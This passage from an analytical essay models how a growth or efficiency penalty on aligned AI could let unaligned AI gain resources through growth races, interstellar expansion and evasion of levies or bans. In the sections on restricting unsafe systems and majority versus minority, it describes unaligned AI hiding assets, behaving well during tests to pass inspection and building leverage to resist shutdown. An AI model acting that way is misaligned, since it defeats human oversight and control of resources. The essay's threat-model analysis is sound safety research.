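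Karnofsky accepts that none of this proves continued growth impossible. He argues that the trend is only a couple of centuries old, so it gives little reason to expect another 10,000 years of it. He also thinks that people who understood how to arrange matter in such valuable ways would probably do it quickly and soon reach a limit, instead of improving by 2% every year.

### Atoms, physical states and value

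The philosopher Toby Ord raised another problem in a comment on Hanson's post. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has a finite number of distinguishable states. If so, the limit may be the number of states, which is much larger than the number of atoms. Ord pointed out that this number could be finite without anyone knowing how large it is or how quickly it grows with the size of the region. He also noted that the conjecture might be false, and that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

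Sandberg and Manheim (2021) calculate in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that the space humanity could reach in 100,000 years could store at most 10^134 bits. Reaching that capacity from a single bit would take 445 doublings. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so if value rose in proportion to the number of states, the economy could double about 10^134 more times.

Economic value need not follow either number. A bigger memory can hold more versions of a film, but it isn't worth more to people who only want to watch one. A better film can also be worth more without using any more atoms or bits. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that any sensible idea of value consists only of storing enormous numbers. Ord's objection therefore shows that counting atoms doesn't settle how many doublings remain, but it doesn't give a better estimate.

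Sandberg and Manheim also calculate what the galaxy could produce if value came from people. They imagine turning all of its mass into 4 × 10^40 humans, ignoring air and food, with each producing $1 million a year. World output would then be 108 doublings above its 2020 level of about $100 trillion. Only about 6.5% of the mass is ordinary matter, and counting only that gives 104 doublings. If each person produced as much as the whole world does today, the 108 would rise to 135. Karnofsky's 234 is another 99 doublings above that, so it is a very generous allowance for growth.

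### GDP and influence

The share formula needs doublings of the resources that give a group influence, such as energy, land, machines and computing power. GDP measures the value of what people produce in a year and can double without changing who controls these resources.

Suppose two groups each own half of the Sun's output and neither can get more. One makes its virtual worlds 1,000 times as valuable, and the other makes its own 500 times as valuable. The first group now has twice the other's GDP, but each still owns half the energy. The second group could copy its rival's designs later and catch up. Entering these ten doublings into the share formula would suggest that the second group had lost half its relative influence, when it had lost little or none.

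The result would be different if the second group traded some of its energy for access to the better virtual worlds. GDP growth would then change who controls the energy, much as in Murphy's example of a rich person who buys the whole supply of food. So virtual goods matter for influence if their owners can trade them for scarce resources, but the owners of those resources can raise their prices or refuse to sell.

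Computing efficiency is more like energy than entertainment. A group that can do twice as much computing with each joule can run twice as many AI workers, which could design better machines or win more customers, so these doublings are worth counting, at least while more computing still gives its owner an advantage. But a group that falls behind in computing efficiency may recover more easily than one that loses energy, because it can copy another group's chip design without taking anything from that group.

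For the Solar System, this gives about 44 doublings if only energy counts, and somewhere in the 60s if gains in computing efficiency count in full. The 234 doublings from the atom argument are doublings of economic value, and most of them might never affect anyone's share of resources.

### How much relative share would survive

The next table applies the share formula to each count of the faster group's doublings. For the reachable galaxies, it uses 113, the middle of the range.

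| Limit | Doublings | Relative share kept, ε = 1% | Relative share kept, ε = 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 0.74 | 0.047 |
| The galaxy | 81 | 0.57 | 0.0036 |
| Reachable galaxies | 113 | 0.46 | 0.0004 |
| About three world economies per atom | 234 | 0.20 | 0.00000009 |

With a 1% penalty, the slower group keeps almost half of its relative share even if both groups grow until they use all the starlight within reach. With a 10% penalty, it loses more than half before they use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. After the 44 doublings it would take to use the Sun's full output, the slower group would keep 0.74 of its relative share at a 1% penalty and 0.047 at 10%. Another 21 doublings from more efficient computing would lower these fractions to 0.64 and 0.011.

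A physical limit applies to the whole economy, and a faster-growing group that starts small can double more times than the whole economy does before reaching it. If the faster group starts with 1% of all resources and its rival has a 10% growth penalty, the faster group doubles about 48.5 times while the whole economy doubles 44 times. The ratio of the slower group's resources to the faster group's then falls to 3.5% of its starting value, and the slower group ends with 77% of all resources. Entering 44 in the formula would give 4.7% and 82% instead.

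The counts beyond the Solar System are much more hypothetical. Once growth depends on reaching new stars, the speed of light limits both groups, and output may stop growing exponentially long before the 81st doubling.

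## What happens when expansion is limited by the speed of light

An economy that already uses all the energy of its own star can grow much further only by reaching other stars, and it can't travel to them faster than light. If its frontier moves outward at a fixed speed v, the economy fills a sphere of radius vt after t years. If stars are spread evenly through space, the number inside the sphere is proportional to (vt)³. That number doubles each time t grows by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2, so each doubling takes 26% longer than the last.

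If the frontier moves at a constant speed, the number of stars reached grows at a rate of 3/t a year, where t is the number of years since expansion began. This rate doesn't depend on the frontier's speed. After 87 years it is 3.5%, the growth rate of an economy that doubles every 20 years, and after 1,000 years it is 0.3%. For an economy that doubles every year, the supply of new stars would grow too slowly after 4.3 years, about the time light takes to reach the nearest star. Better technology could raise output per star for a while, but that has physical limits too.

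The galaxy is a disk about 1,000 light-years thick. Once the frontier has reached the top and bottom of the disk, the number of stars grows only with the square of time, and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. Over much larger distances, matter is spread more evenly, so the cubic rule applies again until the expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the farthest reachable point at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. Even at the speed of light, the last doubling would take more than three billion years.

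### Expanding into separate regions

At this stage a group's share depends on the speed of its frontier. The speed penalty, σ, is the fraction by which one group's frontier is slower than its rival's. If the two groups expand into separate regions, the slower one's sphere has (1 − σ) times the radius and (1 − σ)³ times the volume. With a 1% penalty, it gets 97% of its rival's volume, and with a 10% penalty, 73%.

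This loss doesn't compound, because both groups' resources grow at 3/t a year. The ratio between them is the same after a billion years as after a thousand. By contrast, a 10% growth penalty that lasted for the 37 doublings between one Sun and a galaxy of Suns would leave the slower group with 8% of its original relative share.

The cubic formula is too optimistic for probes that coast, because the expansion of the universe slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how many galaxies probes could reach after a single launch from our galaxy. The last two columns compare each result with the one for the fastest probes.

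| Launch speed (% of light speed) | Farthest reachable galaxy (billion light-years) | Galaxies within reach | Fraction of the 99% figure | (1 − σ)³ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 760 million | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 120 million | 0.03 | 0.13 |

A group can avoid most of the extra loss if its probes periodically stop and accelerate again. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86% farther if it did this once every billion years. If it never slowed down, it would get 90% farther, and the cubic formula would be exact.

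### When one frontier overtakes the other

A speed penalty can cause a much larger loss if the groups want the same stars. Suppose the slower group starts s light-years ahead of its rival and both expand in the same direction. When the rival has traveled x light-years, the slower group's frontier is s + (1 − σ)x light-years from the rival's starting point. The rival catches up when σx = s, after traveling s/σ light-years.

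If stars belong to whoever arrives first, the slower group ends up enclosed in a ball about s/σ light-years across, and the rival can take everything outside it. With a 10-light-year head start and a 1% speed penalty, the ball is 1,000 light-years across and covers about one ten-thousandth of the galaxy's disk.

With a penalty of one part in a trillion, the rival would need ten trillion light-years to catch up, hundreds of times the distance to the farthest reachable galaxy, so the two groups would divide the reachable universe almost equally. With a penalty of about one part in 1.5 billion, the rival would catch up just at the edge of the reachable universe, and the slower group would get about an eighth of the total.

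Aligned and unaligned AI would probably both start in the Solar System, so s could be much smaller than 10 light-years. If they started four light-hours apart, roughly the distance from the Sun to Neptune, even a penalty of one part in a trillion would let the faster side catch up after about 450 million light-years. But a gap of a few hours after such a long journey would matter less than accidents along the way.

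### A race from the same starting point

Sandberg considers two groups that leave the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans. He assumes that they can turn matter entirely into energy. If a group has a mass R to spend and makes probes with a total mass of M, it can use the rest to accelerate them to a speed of

v = c√(1 − (M/R)²)

where c is the speed of light. A group that uses a tenth of its mass for probes reaches 99.5% of light speed. If its rival has 10% fewer resources and builds the same probes, they travel only 0.12% more slowly. In a separate region, the rival would lose about 0.4% of the stars it could otherwise have reached. In a race to a star 100 light-years away, it would arrive six weeks late and get nothing.

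So the richer group can win every star that both want, which makes half of all resources an important threshold. In an earlier example, humans started with 99% of everything, had a 10% growth penalty, and still had 77% after the whole economy had doubled 44 times. If the race began then, and aligned AI could build probes as good as the other group's, humans could take almost everything. If humans had instead started with half, the same penalty could leave them with almost nothing.

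One way for the poorer group to avoid this result is to send fewer but faster probes to a few good targets. The richer group could do the same if it knew of the plan, so secrecy would be valuable.

A poorer group could gather resources before the main race. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the Solar System's initial resources reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its rival, which can manage only 55% of light speed, would take 361 years. But if the rival first collects resources from nearby stars and then launches faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. Less than seven years of collecting isn't enough, and more than 40 gives the first group too much of a head start. The richer group could prevent this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

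Finally, both groups might reach a practical speed limit. Dust can destroy a fast probe, and thin gas between the stars heats it. Sandberg estimates that a one-meter cube-shaped probe would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin one could go faster. At the limit, a group can use extra resources only to send more probes. Each probe has a chance of arriving first, so the poorer group can win some of the time.

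### Expanding first and spending later

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a civilization that wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives would be almost as competitive in space as one that wants only to spread as fast as possible.

His first premise is that the welfare-minded civilization can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies, and only then use its resources for welfare. This is strategy stealing applied to space, and it depends on the probes keeping their original goals for billions of years. Shulman thought they could, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

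The second premise is that these goals add almost nothing to what a probe must carry. A self-replicating probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and extensive technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that instructions to produce welfare later might add one part in a billion to this data and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the welfare-minded civilization would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind its rival over 10 billion light-years.

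Other estimates make his guess look reasonable. Armstrong and Sandberg think a probe's data would weigh no more than a few grams, and they mostly consider a self-copying machine of 30 grams. If data made up a tenth of a probe's mass, adding a billionth more data would make the probe heavier by one part in ten billion. At 99.5% of light speed, this would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion, according to Sandberg's formula.

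Shulman's third premise is that the reachable universe is too small for such a slight penalty to matter. In an endless universe full of unclaimed stars, any penalty would eventually let the faster civilization surround the slower one. But because our universe is expanding, civilizations can spread only a few billion light-years, which is far too short a distance for a difference of one part in a trillion to have that effect.

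He added that the welfare-minded civilization wouldn't have to burn everything to keep up. There is less to gain from extra speed as fewer unclaimed galaxies remain, and there is no reason to burn the last ones.

Hanson accepted much of this in a reply to Shulman, but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That seems right if people can reliably set an AI's goals, which alignment research is trying to make possible.

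The estimate of one part in a trillion covers only the weight of the instructions. If aligned AI also built worse engines or took longer to copy itself, the penalty could be millions of times larger. How much this would matter depends partly on how often probes have to stop.

### Many short trips or a few long ones

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who hop between "oases" such as stars. A probe lands, builds an economy, and uses it to launch more probes. Nobody can enforce claims to empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. After enough hops, only the colonists with the fastest strategies remain at the frontier. They launch so many risky probes that, on average, only one per oasis survives to settle another.

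In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson describes how such expansion would lead colonists at the front to spend almost nothing on luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after they leave. He gives this picture at least a 5% chance of applying to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

The main disagreement with Shulman is about how many hops probes would need. Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip. Armstrong and Sandberg think probes could fly straight to other galaxies, and that two or three stages would be enough to reach every star within range. They calculate that dust would destroy most probes on the longest trips at 99% of light speed, but that sending 40 to each galaxy should get one through.

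Suppose a group stops for a ten-day safety review at every landing. If it makes a landing every ten years and otherwise travels near the speed of light, the reviews slow it by about 0.27%. A rival that started 10 light-years behind and skipped the reviews would overtake it after about 3,700 light-years. If the group made only three landings in a billion light-years, the reviews would delay it by a month in total.

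Losses can also compound from one landing to the next. If a group that cares about welfare sends out 0.1% fewer surviving probes at each stop, it keeps 99.7% of its relative numbers after three stops. Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years takes about 10,000 stops, which would leave it with 0.005%. So small penalties still matter under light-speed limits if expansion happens in many short steps.

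But Hanson also describes how less ruthless groups could keep a large share. An oasis far behind the front is of little further use in the race, so colonists can leave a few settlers there without losing much speed. Those settlers can then fill the region and defend it. Each group's final share would depend on how common its ancestors were at the front and how often they left settlers behind. This is close to Shulman's plan, except that the settlers take over region by region instead of waiting for the whole race to end.

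### Locusts

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed rivals whose strategy might be harder to copy. He called them "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. On reaching a galaxy, they might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. A group that wants galaxies in order to make something with them, whether happy people or paperclips, can't copy this strategy without burning the galaxies it wants to use.

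Carlsmith distinguishes this from an ordinary wasteful race. If two groups both want to use the galaxies, both would prefer to burn less, so they have a reason to make a deal. Locusts have no such reason, because they want to burn resources. The alternative is to stop anyone from creating locusts or letting them become powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need some control of this kind, but he worries about how much power it would give whoever was in charge.

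Physics partly determines how much speed locusts could gain. By Sandberg's formula, a group whose probes travel at 99.5% of light speed would go only about 0.5% faster if it used ten times the resources per probe. In a region of its own, the faster group would gain about 1.5% more stars. But if it started 10 light-years behind a group travelling at the original speed and raced it for the same stars, it would overtake that group after about 2,000 light-years.

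Sandberg doubts that such a race would consume much, because a group needs relatively few resources to reach any practical speed limit. The Solar System could supply a launch at 87% of light speed. Launching probes so much faster that they start to produce new particles from the faint radiation that fills space would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as the slower launch needs. If everyone can reach the maximum speed, locusts gain nothing by burning another galaxy, except perhaps more probes. The argument therefore depends heavily on a practical speed limit, and nobody knows exactly where that limit would be.

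### Whether defense is easier than attack

All of these calculations assume that a group can keep the stars it reaches. Hanson thinks it could, because moving an invading force between stars uses more resources than the invader would gain, and even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with few resources. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their resources if they were about to lose them, which would leave the invader worse off.

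Such threats work less well against an attacker that wants destruction. Hanson also allows that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis using few resources, even if nobody could capture it. One commenter on Carlsmith's argument put the chance that defense is easier than attack at about 80%, but noted that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. Nobody has experience of war between stars, so this estimate is little more than a guess. If attack is easier, groups would have to keep devoting resources to weapons after the race ended, and their shares could keep changing.

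### When the shares are settled

If groups agree on how to divide space before they leave, and can keep what they claim, a growth penalty matters only until then. After 44 doublings, a 10% growth penalty leaves the slower group with 4.7% of its initial relative share. A 1% speed penalty in its own region would lower this only to 4.6%.

Departure could come well before the 44th doubling. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch small fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within their range. An economy that used a tenth of its energy for this could supply enough in a century after about 29 doublings from today's energy use, or in a year after about 35. At 29 doublings and a 10% penalty, the slower group would have 13% of its relative share left. But these figures depend on a self-copying machine that weighs only 30 grams. With a 500-ton machine,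 the same project would require 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

Early claims might also not last. Hanson finds that, under some conditions, the best strategy is to wait until growth at home starts to slow. While the home economy is growing quickly, later colonists can leave with much more wealth and better technology, and could overrun those who left early. In that case, the shares that matter are those held near the end of exponential growth.

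The rule for dividing resources could matter as much as growth. In the Forethought essay on national growth, Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the Solar System's resources. He leaves the question open. Other countries might insist on their 40%, especially if they expected to be powerless afterward, but moving first could bring a large advantage. If the leader took 90%, everyone else's relative share would fall from 0.67 to 0.11. A 10% growth penalty would take about 26 doublings to cause the same fall.

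Even if countries divided the Solar System's resources in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Davidson imagines a country that has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Other countries would normally catch up once technology reached its limits. But if the leader had already taken 90% of the Solar System, the other countries would still have only a tenth of the resources after copying all of its technology.

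The timing of an agreement matters more than the timing of departure. Christiano thinks a delay of decades matters little on cosmic timescales. The reachable region has a radius of about 15 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year a year, so if everyone waited 50 years, about one hundred-millionth of the reachable galaxies would be lost. But if one group waited and an equally fast rival didn't, the rival would arrive first at every galaxy they both wanted. Sandberg notes that groups can't enforce rules on each other once they are far enough apart, so they would have to agree on rules before anyone left.

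## How large a penalty could be borne or corrected

To keep at least a fraction f of its starting relative share while the faster group doubles D times, the slower group needs 2^(−εD) to be at least f. Taking base-2 logarithms and dividing by D gives the largest growth penalty it can tolerate:

ε ≤ log2(1/f) / D

Keeping half of a resource share means falling no more than one doubling behind. Over the 44 doublings it would take to use the Sun's whole output, that allows a penalty of 1/44, or 2.3%. Over the 81 doublings it would take to use all the starlight in the galaxy, it allows 1.2%.

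| Relative share kept | Largest ε over 13 doublings | Over 44 | Over 81 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 26% | 7.5% | 4.1% |

### Keeping a majority

A group that starts far ahead can lose most of its relative share and still own most of the resources. Suppose humans start with 99%, have a 10% growth penalty, and the whole economy doubles 44 times. If the economy's starting size is 1, the faster group grows from 0.01 by a factor of G, and humans grow from 0.99 by a factor of G^0.9, so:

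0.01G + 0.99G^0.9 = 2^44

Trial and error gives a G of about 2^48.5. The ratio of human resources to the faster group's is then 99 × 2^(−4.85), or 3.4, so humans own 3.4/4.4, or 77%, of the total. If the economy doubles 81 times, G is about 2^87.3, the ratio is 99 × 2^(−8.73), or 0.23, and humans own 19%. Humans keep their majority only in the first case, but the ratio falls by more than 96% in both.

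The largest penalty that still leaves the slower group with half the economy after N doublings is that group's starting lead, measured in doublings, divided by the number of times the faster group has doubled. A faster group that starts with a share s and ends with half has doubled N − 1 + log2(1/s) times. For a 99-to-1 lead and 44 doublings of the economy, the largest penalty is 6.63/49.6, or 13.4%.

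| Slower group's starting share | Largest ε that keeps half after the economy doubles 44 times | After 81 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 99% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The tolerable penalty depends heavily on the share of resources unaligned AI controls at the start. If that share is 10% instead of 1%, humans can bear only about half as large a penalty.

How much a loss of share matters also depends on what people want the resources for. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that people usually benefit less from each extra dollar as they get richer. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of wealth, every doubling is worth the same. In the 81-doubling case, humans double their wealth 78.6 times instead of the 81 times they would have if both groups had grown equally fast, so they lose 3% of the benefit of growth. But if they want to create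 as many happy lives as possible, and each life needs the same resources, they lose 81% of the lives they could have created.

### Christiano's 10% and tenfold gaps

On Arbital, Christiano judged that society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe AI, but probably couldn't handle a tenfold one. He measured a system's efficiency as the cost of the cheapest system that can do the same task divided by the system's own cost, so a system with 90% efficiency costs about 11% more than the cheapest one.

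This cost gap equals the growth penalty only if AI does all the work, equipment lasts a long time, and both groups reinvest the same share of their output. Depreciation makes the penalty larger. With 5% depreciation and 3% growth, a 10% loss of output causes a 27% growth penalty. The penalty could also be smaller than the cost gap, because if AI accounts for only a fifth of a group's costs, a 10% gap lowers its output by about 2%.

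This protection would disappear as AI took over more of the work. Christiano also pointed out that human involvement becomes relatively more expensive as AI gets cheaper, so an efficient system must eventually need almost no human labor. The efficiency gap for a safe system that relies on human supervision could therefore grow from small to large.

The next table treats the efficiency gap as ε and again starts humans at 99%.

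| Efficiency of safe AI | ε | Human share after the economy doubles 44 times | After 81 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 1% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 84% |
| 90% | 10% | 77% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 90% | almost zero | almost zero |

Christiano's pessimism about a tenfold gap looks right, because unaligned AI that started with 1% of resources would catch up before the whole economy had doubled twice. His optimism about a 10% gap is harder to justify by arithmetic alone, because it depends on a large initial lead and on growth stopping near the limits of the Solar System.

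He concluded that raising the efficiency of safe AI from 10% to 90% would be worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%, and that researchers didn't need to aim for 100%. In the table, however, going from 10% to 80% gains humans very little, while going from 90% to 95% gains them 18 percentage points after 44 doublings and 65 after 81. Stopping at 90% makes sense only if social measures can deal with most of the remaining gap.

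Christiano expected some help from such measures. He thought researchers would prefer to work on projects they believed were good for people, which would make safe systems somewhat better and put unsafe projects at a disadvantage. If this cut a 10% gap to 2%, humans who started with 99% of resources would still have about 98% after 44 doublings. He expected this kind of informal coordination to make up for small gaps, but was unsure about large ones. The effect also depends on developers needing human researchers, so it may weaken as AI does more of the research.

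Christiano thought a tenfold efficiency gap might be tolerable in one situation, where AI became vastly superhuman within days or weeks. The first developer might then be able to take over the world before anyone caught up. With a safe system a tenth as efficient, this might take ten weeks instead of one, which would matter only if a rival was close behind. Christiano thought such a sudden jump was unlikely, and he was skeptical that a takeover by one project was feasible or desirable.

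Nobody has measured whether the real penalty is closer to 1% or 20%. ε can't be calculated from OpenAI's figure for the cost of monitoring or Anthropic's for safety research, because neither shows how much faster the company would have grown without the expense. A small penalty would also be hard to measure directly. At the world's recent growth rate of 3.7% a year, a 2.3% penalty would lower growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

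### A levy on growth

If an authority takes a fraction λ of everything the faster group adds to its resources, that group's growth rate falls from g to (1 − λ)g. Setting λ equal to the growth penalty ε makes the two groups grow at the same rate. A 10% levy would therefore cancel a 10% penalty, and someone choosing between safe and unsafe AI for profit would no longer gain by choosing the unsafe one.

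The rate can be lower if the slower group receives the money. Let F be the faster group's resources and S the slower group's. The transfer adds λgF/S to the slower group's growth rate, so the two rates are equal when:

λ = ε × S/(F + S)

With a 10% penalty, the levy would have to be 9.9% if the slower group owned 99% of everything, but only 5% if it owned half.

A wealth tax that offsets a growth penalty has to rise as growth speeds up. A 10% growth penalty is a gap of about 0.35 percentage points a year when doublings take 20 years, but 6.9 points when they take one year. A tax just large enough to cancel the first gap would cancel only a twentieth of the second. The tax authority would also have to collect more often. If doublings took 30 days and it waited a year to collect, it would need to take 57% of the faster-growing group's resources to restore the original ratio.

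In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell makes a similar case for taxing people's wealth. At present, when rich people buy more machines, each machine earns less and wages rise, because machines need workers. If machines could work without people, this correction would stop, and whoever saved the most would keep getting richer relative to everyone else. Trammell argues that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital or the income from it would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich gave away far more than they ever have. The same reasoning suggests that market forces wouldn't close a gap between aligned and unaligned AI.

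To collect the levy, the authority must know which assets serve unaligned AI and how fast they are growing. It doesn't need to know ε in advance, since it could raise the levy whenever the faster group's share rose. But the faster group could hide assets behind human owners, and some assets are hard to value anyway. Trammell reports that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, a trend that economists attribute mainly to the growing importance of assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders struggle to assess.

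The levy also has to apply almost everywhere. Suppose it covers nine tenths of the faster group's assets. With a 10% growth penalty, the untaxed tenth would grow 21-fold relative to the slower group's assets over 44 doublings, while the taxed assets would only keep pace with them. The faster group's total would therefore triple relative to the slower group's (0.9 + 0.1 × 21 = 3), and it would grow even more if the faster group moved more assets beyond the levy's reach.

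Countries might agree to collect the levy and then break the agreement to attract investment. Assadi describes a proposal for environmental treaties in which each country deposits a large sum in advance and loses the deposit if it cheats. With a 10% penalty, a country that secretly exempted all its assets would gain about 7% in relative wealth per doubling. A deposit somewhat larger than 7% of its wealth could deter cheating if others noticed within one doubling. If they took ten doublings to notice, cheating would double the country's relative wealth, so the deposit would have to be as large as everything else it owned.

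### Restricting unsafe systems

Governments could instead forbid people to build or use unsafe AI. The larger the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI, the more governments would have to cooperate. Christiano argued that if unsafe systems were only modestly more efficient, action by the most efficient jurisdictions would be enough. A developer with a 10% advantage from unsafe AI would gain nothing by moving to a country where everything costs 20% more. With a tenfold advantage, moving would be profitable even if costs there were five times as high, so almost every country would have to enforce the ban. Christiano would be surprised if countries managed that, given how hard they find problems like nuclear disarmament.

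Inspectors would need to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, including unsafe ones that behave well during tests. Assadi illustrates how inspections can go wrong with the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which asked programmers to write software for checking whether two countries were dismantling nuclear warheads. The code had to look honest to expert readers while approving fakes. The winning program changed how much data it analyzed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Large neural networks are much harder to read than a short program, so a hidden trick in one could be harder to find.

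Some rivals enforce restrictions on one another without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, and moved one spot along each day. They did the monitoring themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a fisher can see a boat in the wrong place more easily than a government can tell what a foreign data center is training.

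Faster growth would also give inspectors less time. The table shows how long unaligned AI would take to grow from 1% to half of all resources if it doubled at a constant pace.

| Growth penalty on everyone else | Doublings of unaligned AI | 20-year doublings | One-year doublings | 30-day doublings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 66 | 1,330 years | 66 years | 5.4 years |
| 50% | 13 | 265 years | 13 years | 13 months |
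| 90% | 7.4 | 147 years | 7.4 years | 7 months |

At a 10% penalty, the economy would reach the limit of the Sun's output before unaligned AI caught up. At a 90% penalty, with 30-day doublings, governments would have seven months to find the unaligned system, agree on what to do and shut it down.

### A majority against a minority

People who controlled 99% of all resources might try to destroy or confiscate the other 1%. They would have to find every hostile system, including any hidden copies. They would also have to agree on who should take the risk of attacking, since all of them would benefit from success whether or not they helped.

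Even a large majority of world output might not be enough. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output could have considerable leverage over the other 95%. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

If unaligned AI could defend itself once it had 5% of all resources, the majority would have to act long before the two sides were equal. With a 10% growth penalty on everyone else, unaligned AI would grow from 1% to 5% in 24 doublings. That would take almost 480 years if each doubling took 20 years, but only two years if each took 30 days. A smaller group might be able to make equally serious threats, in which case the majority would have even less time.

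The two sides could negotiate, but they might not trust each other to keep a deal. Assadi imagines two countries that agree that the stronger would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting, but the weaker country might fear that its rival would use its new strength to demand more. A growth penalty makes this fear worse, because the faster group gets stronger even if it takes nothing. The slower group might therefore attack early even when a lasting deal would be better for both.

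Technology could make promises more reliable. For example, the two sides might jointly build machines that enforce their agreement, or AI systems might show each other their code. Assadi doubts that anyone should count on this, since an observer may learn little about what a neural network will do from reading its code. Carlsmith's locusts, however, would refuse any agreement that slowed their growth.

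### When competition decides the future

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be a historical example. Early farmers were less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming.

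Assadi argues that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without a world government, strong coordination between many groups, or a strong advantage for defenders. A world government could ban practices that help a group compete but that people don't want, and coordinated groups could agree to do the same. With good enough defenses, a group could ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

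If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of the three conditions exists, its probability is at least the chance that none exists. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones have failed, gets a minimum of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. To get a minimum below 1%, they would have to give each condition a chance of almost 80%. Assadi doesn't estimate these chances, but concludes that one would have to be very confident about the future to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary one.

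If the penalty is small, humans might also keep most of their share because growth could end before competition changes much. Under the growth formula, a 1% penalty leaves humans who start with 99% of resources with 98.6% after the economy has doubled 44 times, even with no government, agreement or special defenses. But groups could keep fighting over a fixed amount of resources after growth ended. Assadi thinks slower technological change could even strengthen competitive pressure, because the most successful institutions would have time to spread before a new technology changed which ones did best. A small penalty would therefore protect humans only until the economy stopped growing, unless they could then defend what they had or agree on how to divide it.

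A world government could prevent evasion, since unaligned AI would have no untaxed country to move to. The government would have to last as long as the growth penalty mattered. For 44 doublings, that would be 880 years if each took 20 years, but less than four years if each took 30 days. Faster growth would leave less time to set up the government but would also shorten the time it had to last.

A global government could be dangerous because it might last too long. Assadi cites Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no successful foreign country to compare themselves with, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Coordination between independent states may be safer, but it brings back the problems of cheating and enforcement.

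Assadi also questions whether deliberate efforts would do much good. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to restrain competition may fail. This objection applies less to making aligned AI more efficient, because developers would have a commercial reason to adopt the improvements. Greater efficiency would also leave less for a government to correct. At a 2.3% growth penalty, humans who started with 99% of all resources would still own 98% after the economy had doubled 44 times, without any levy.
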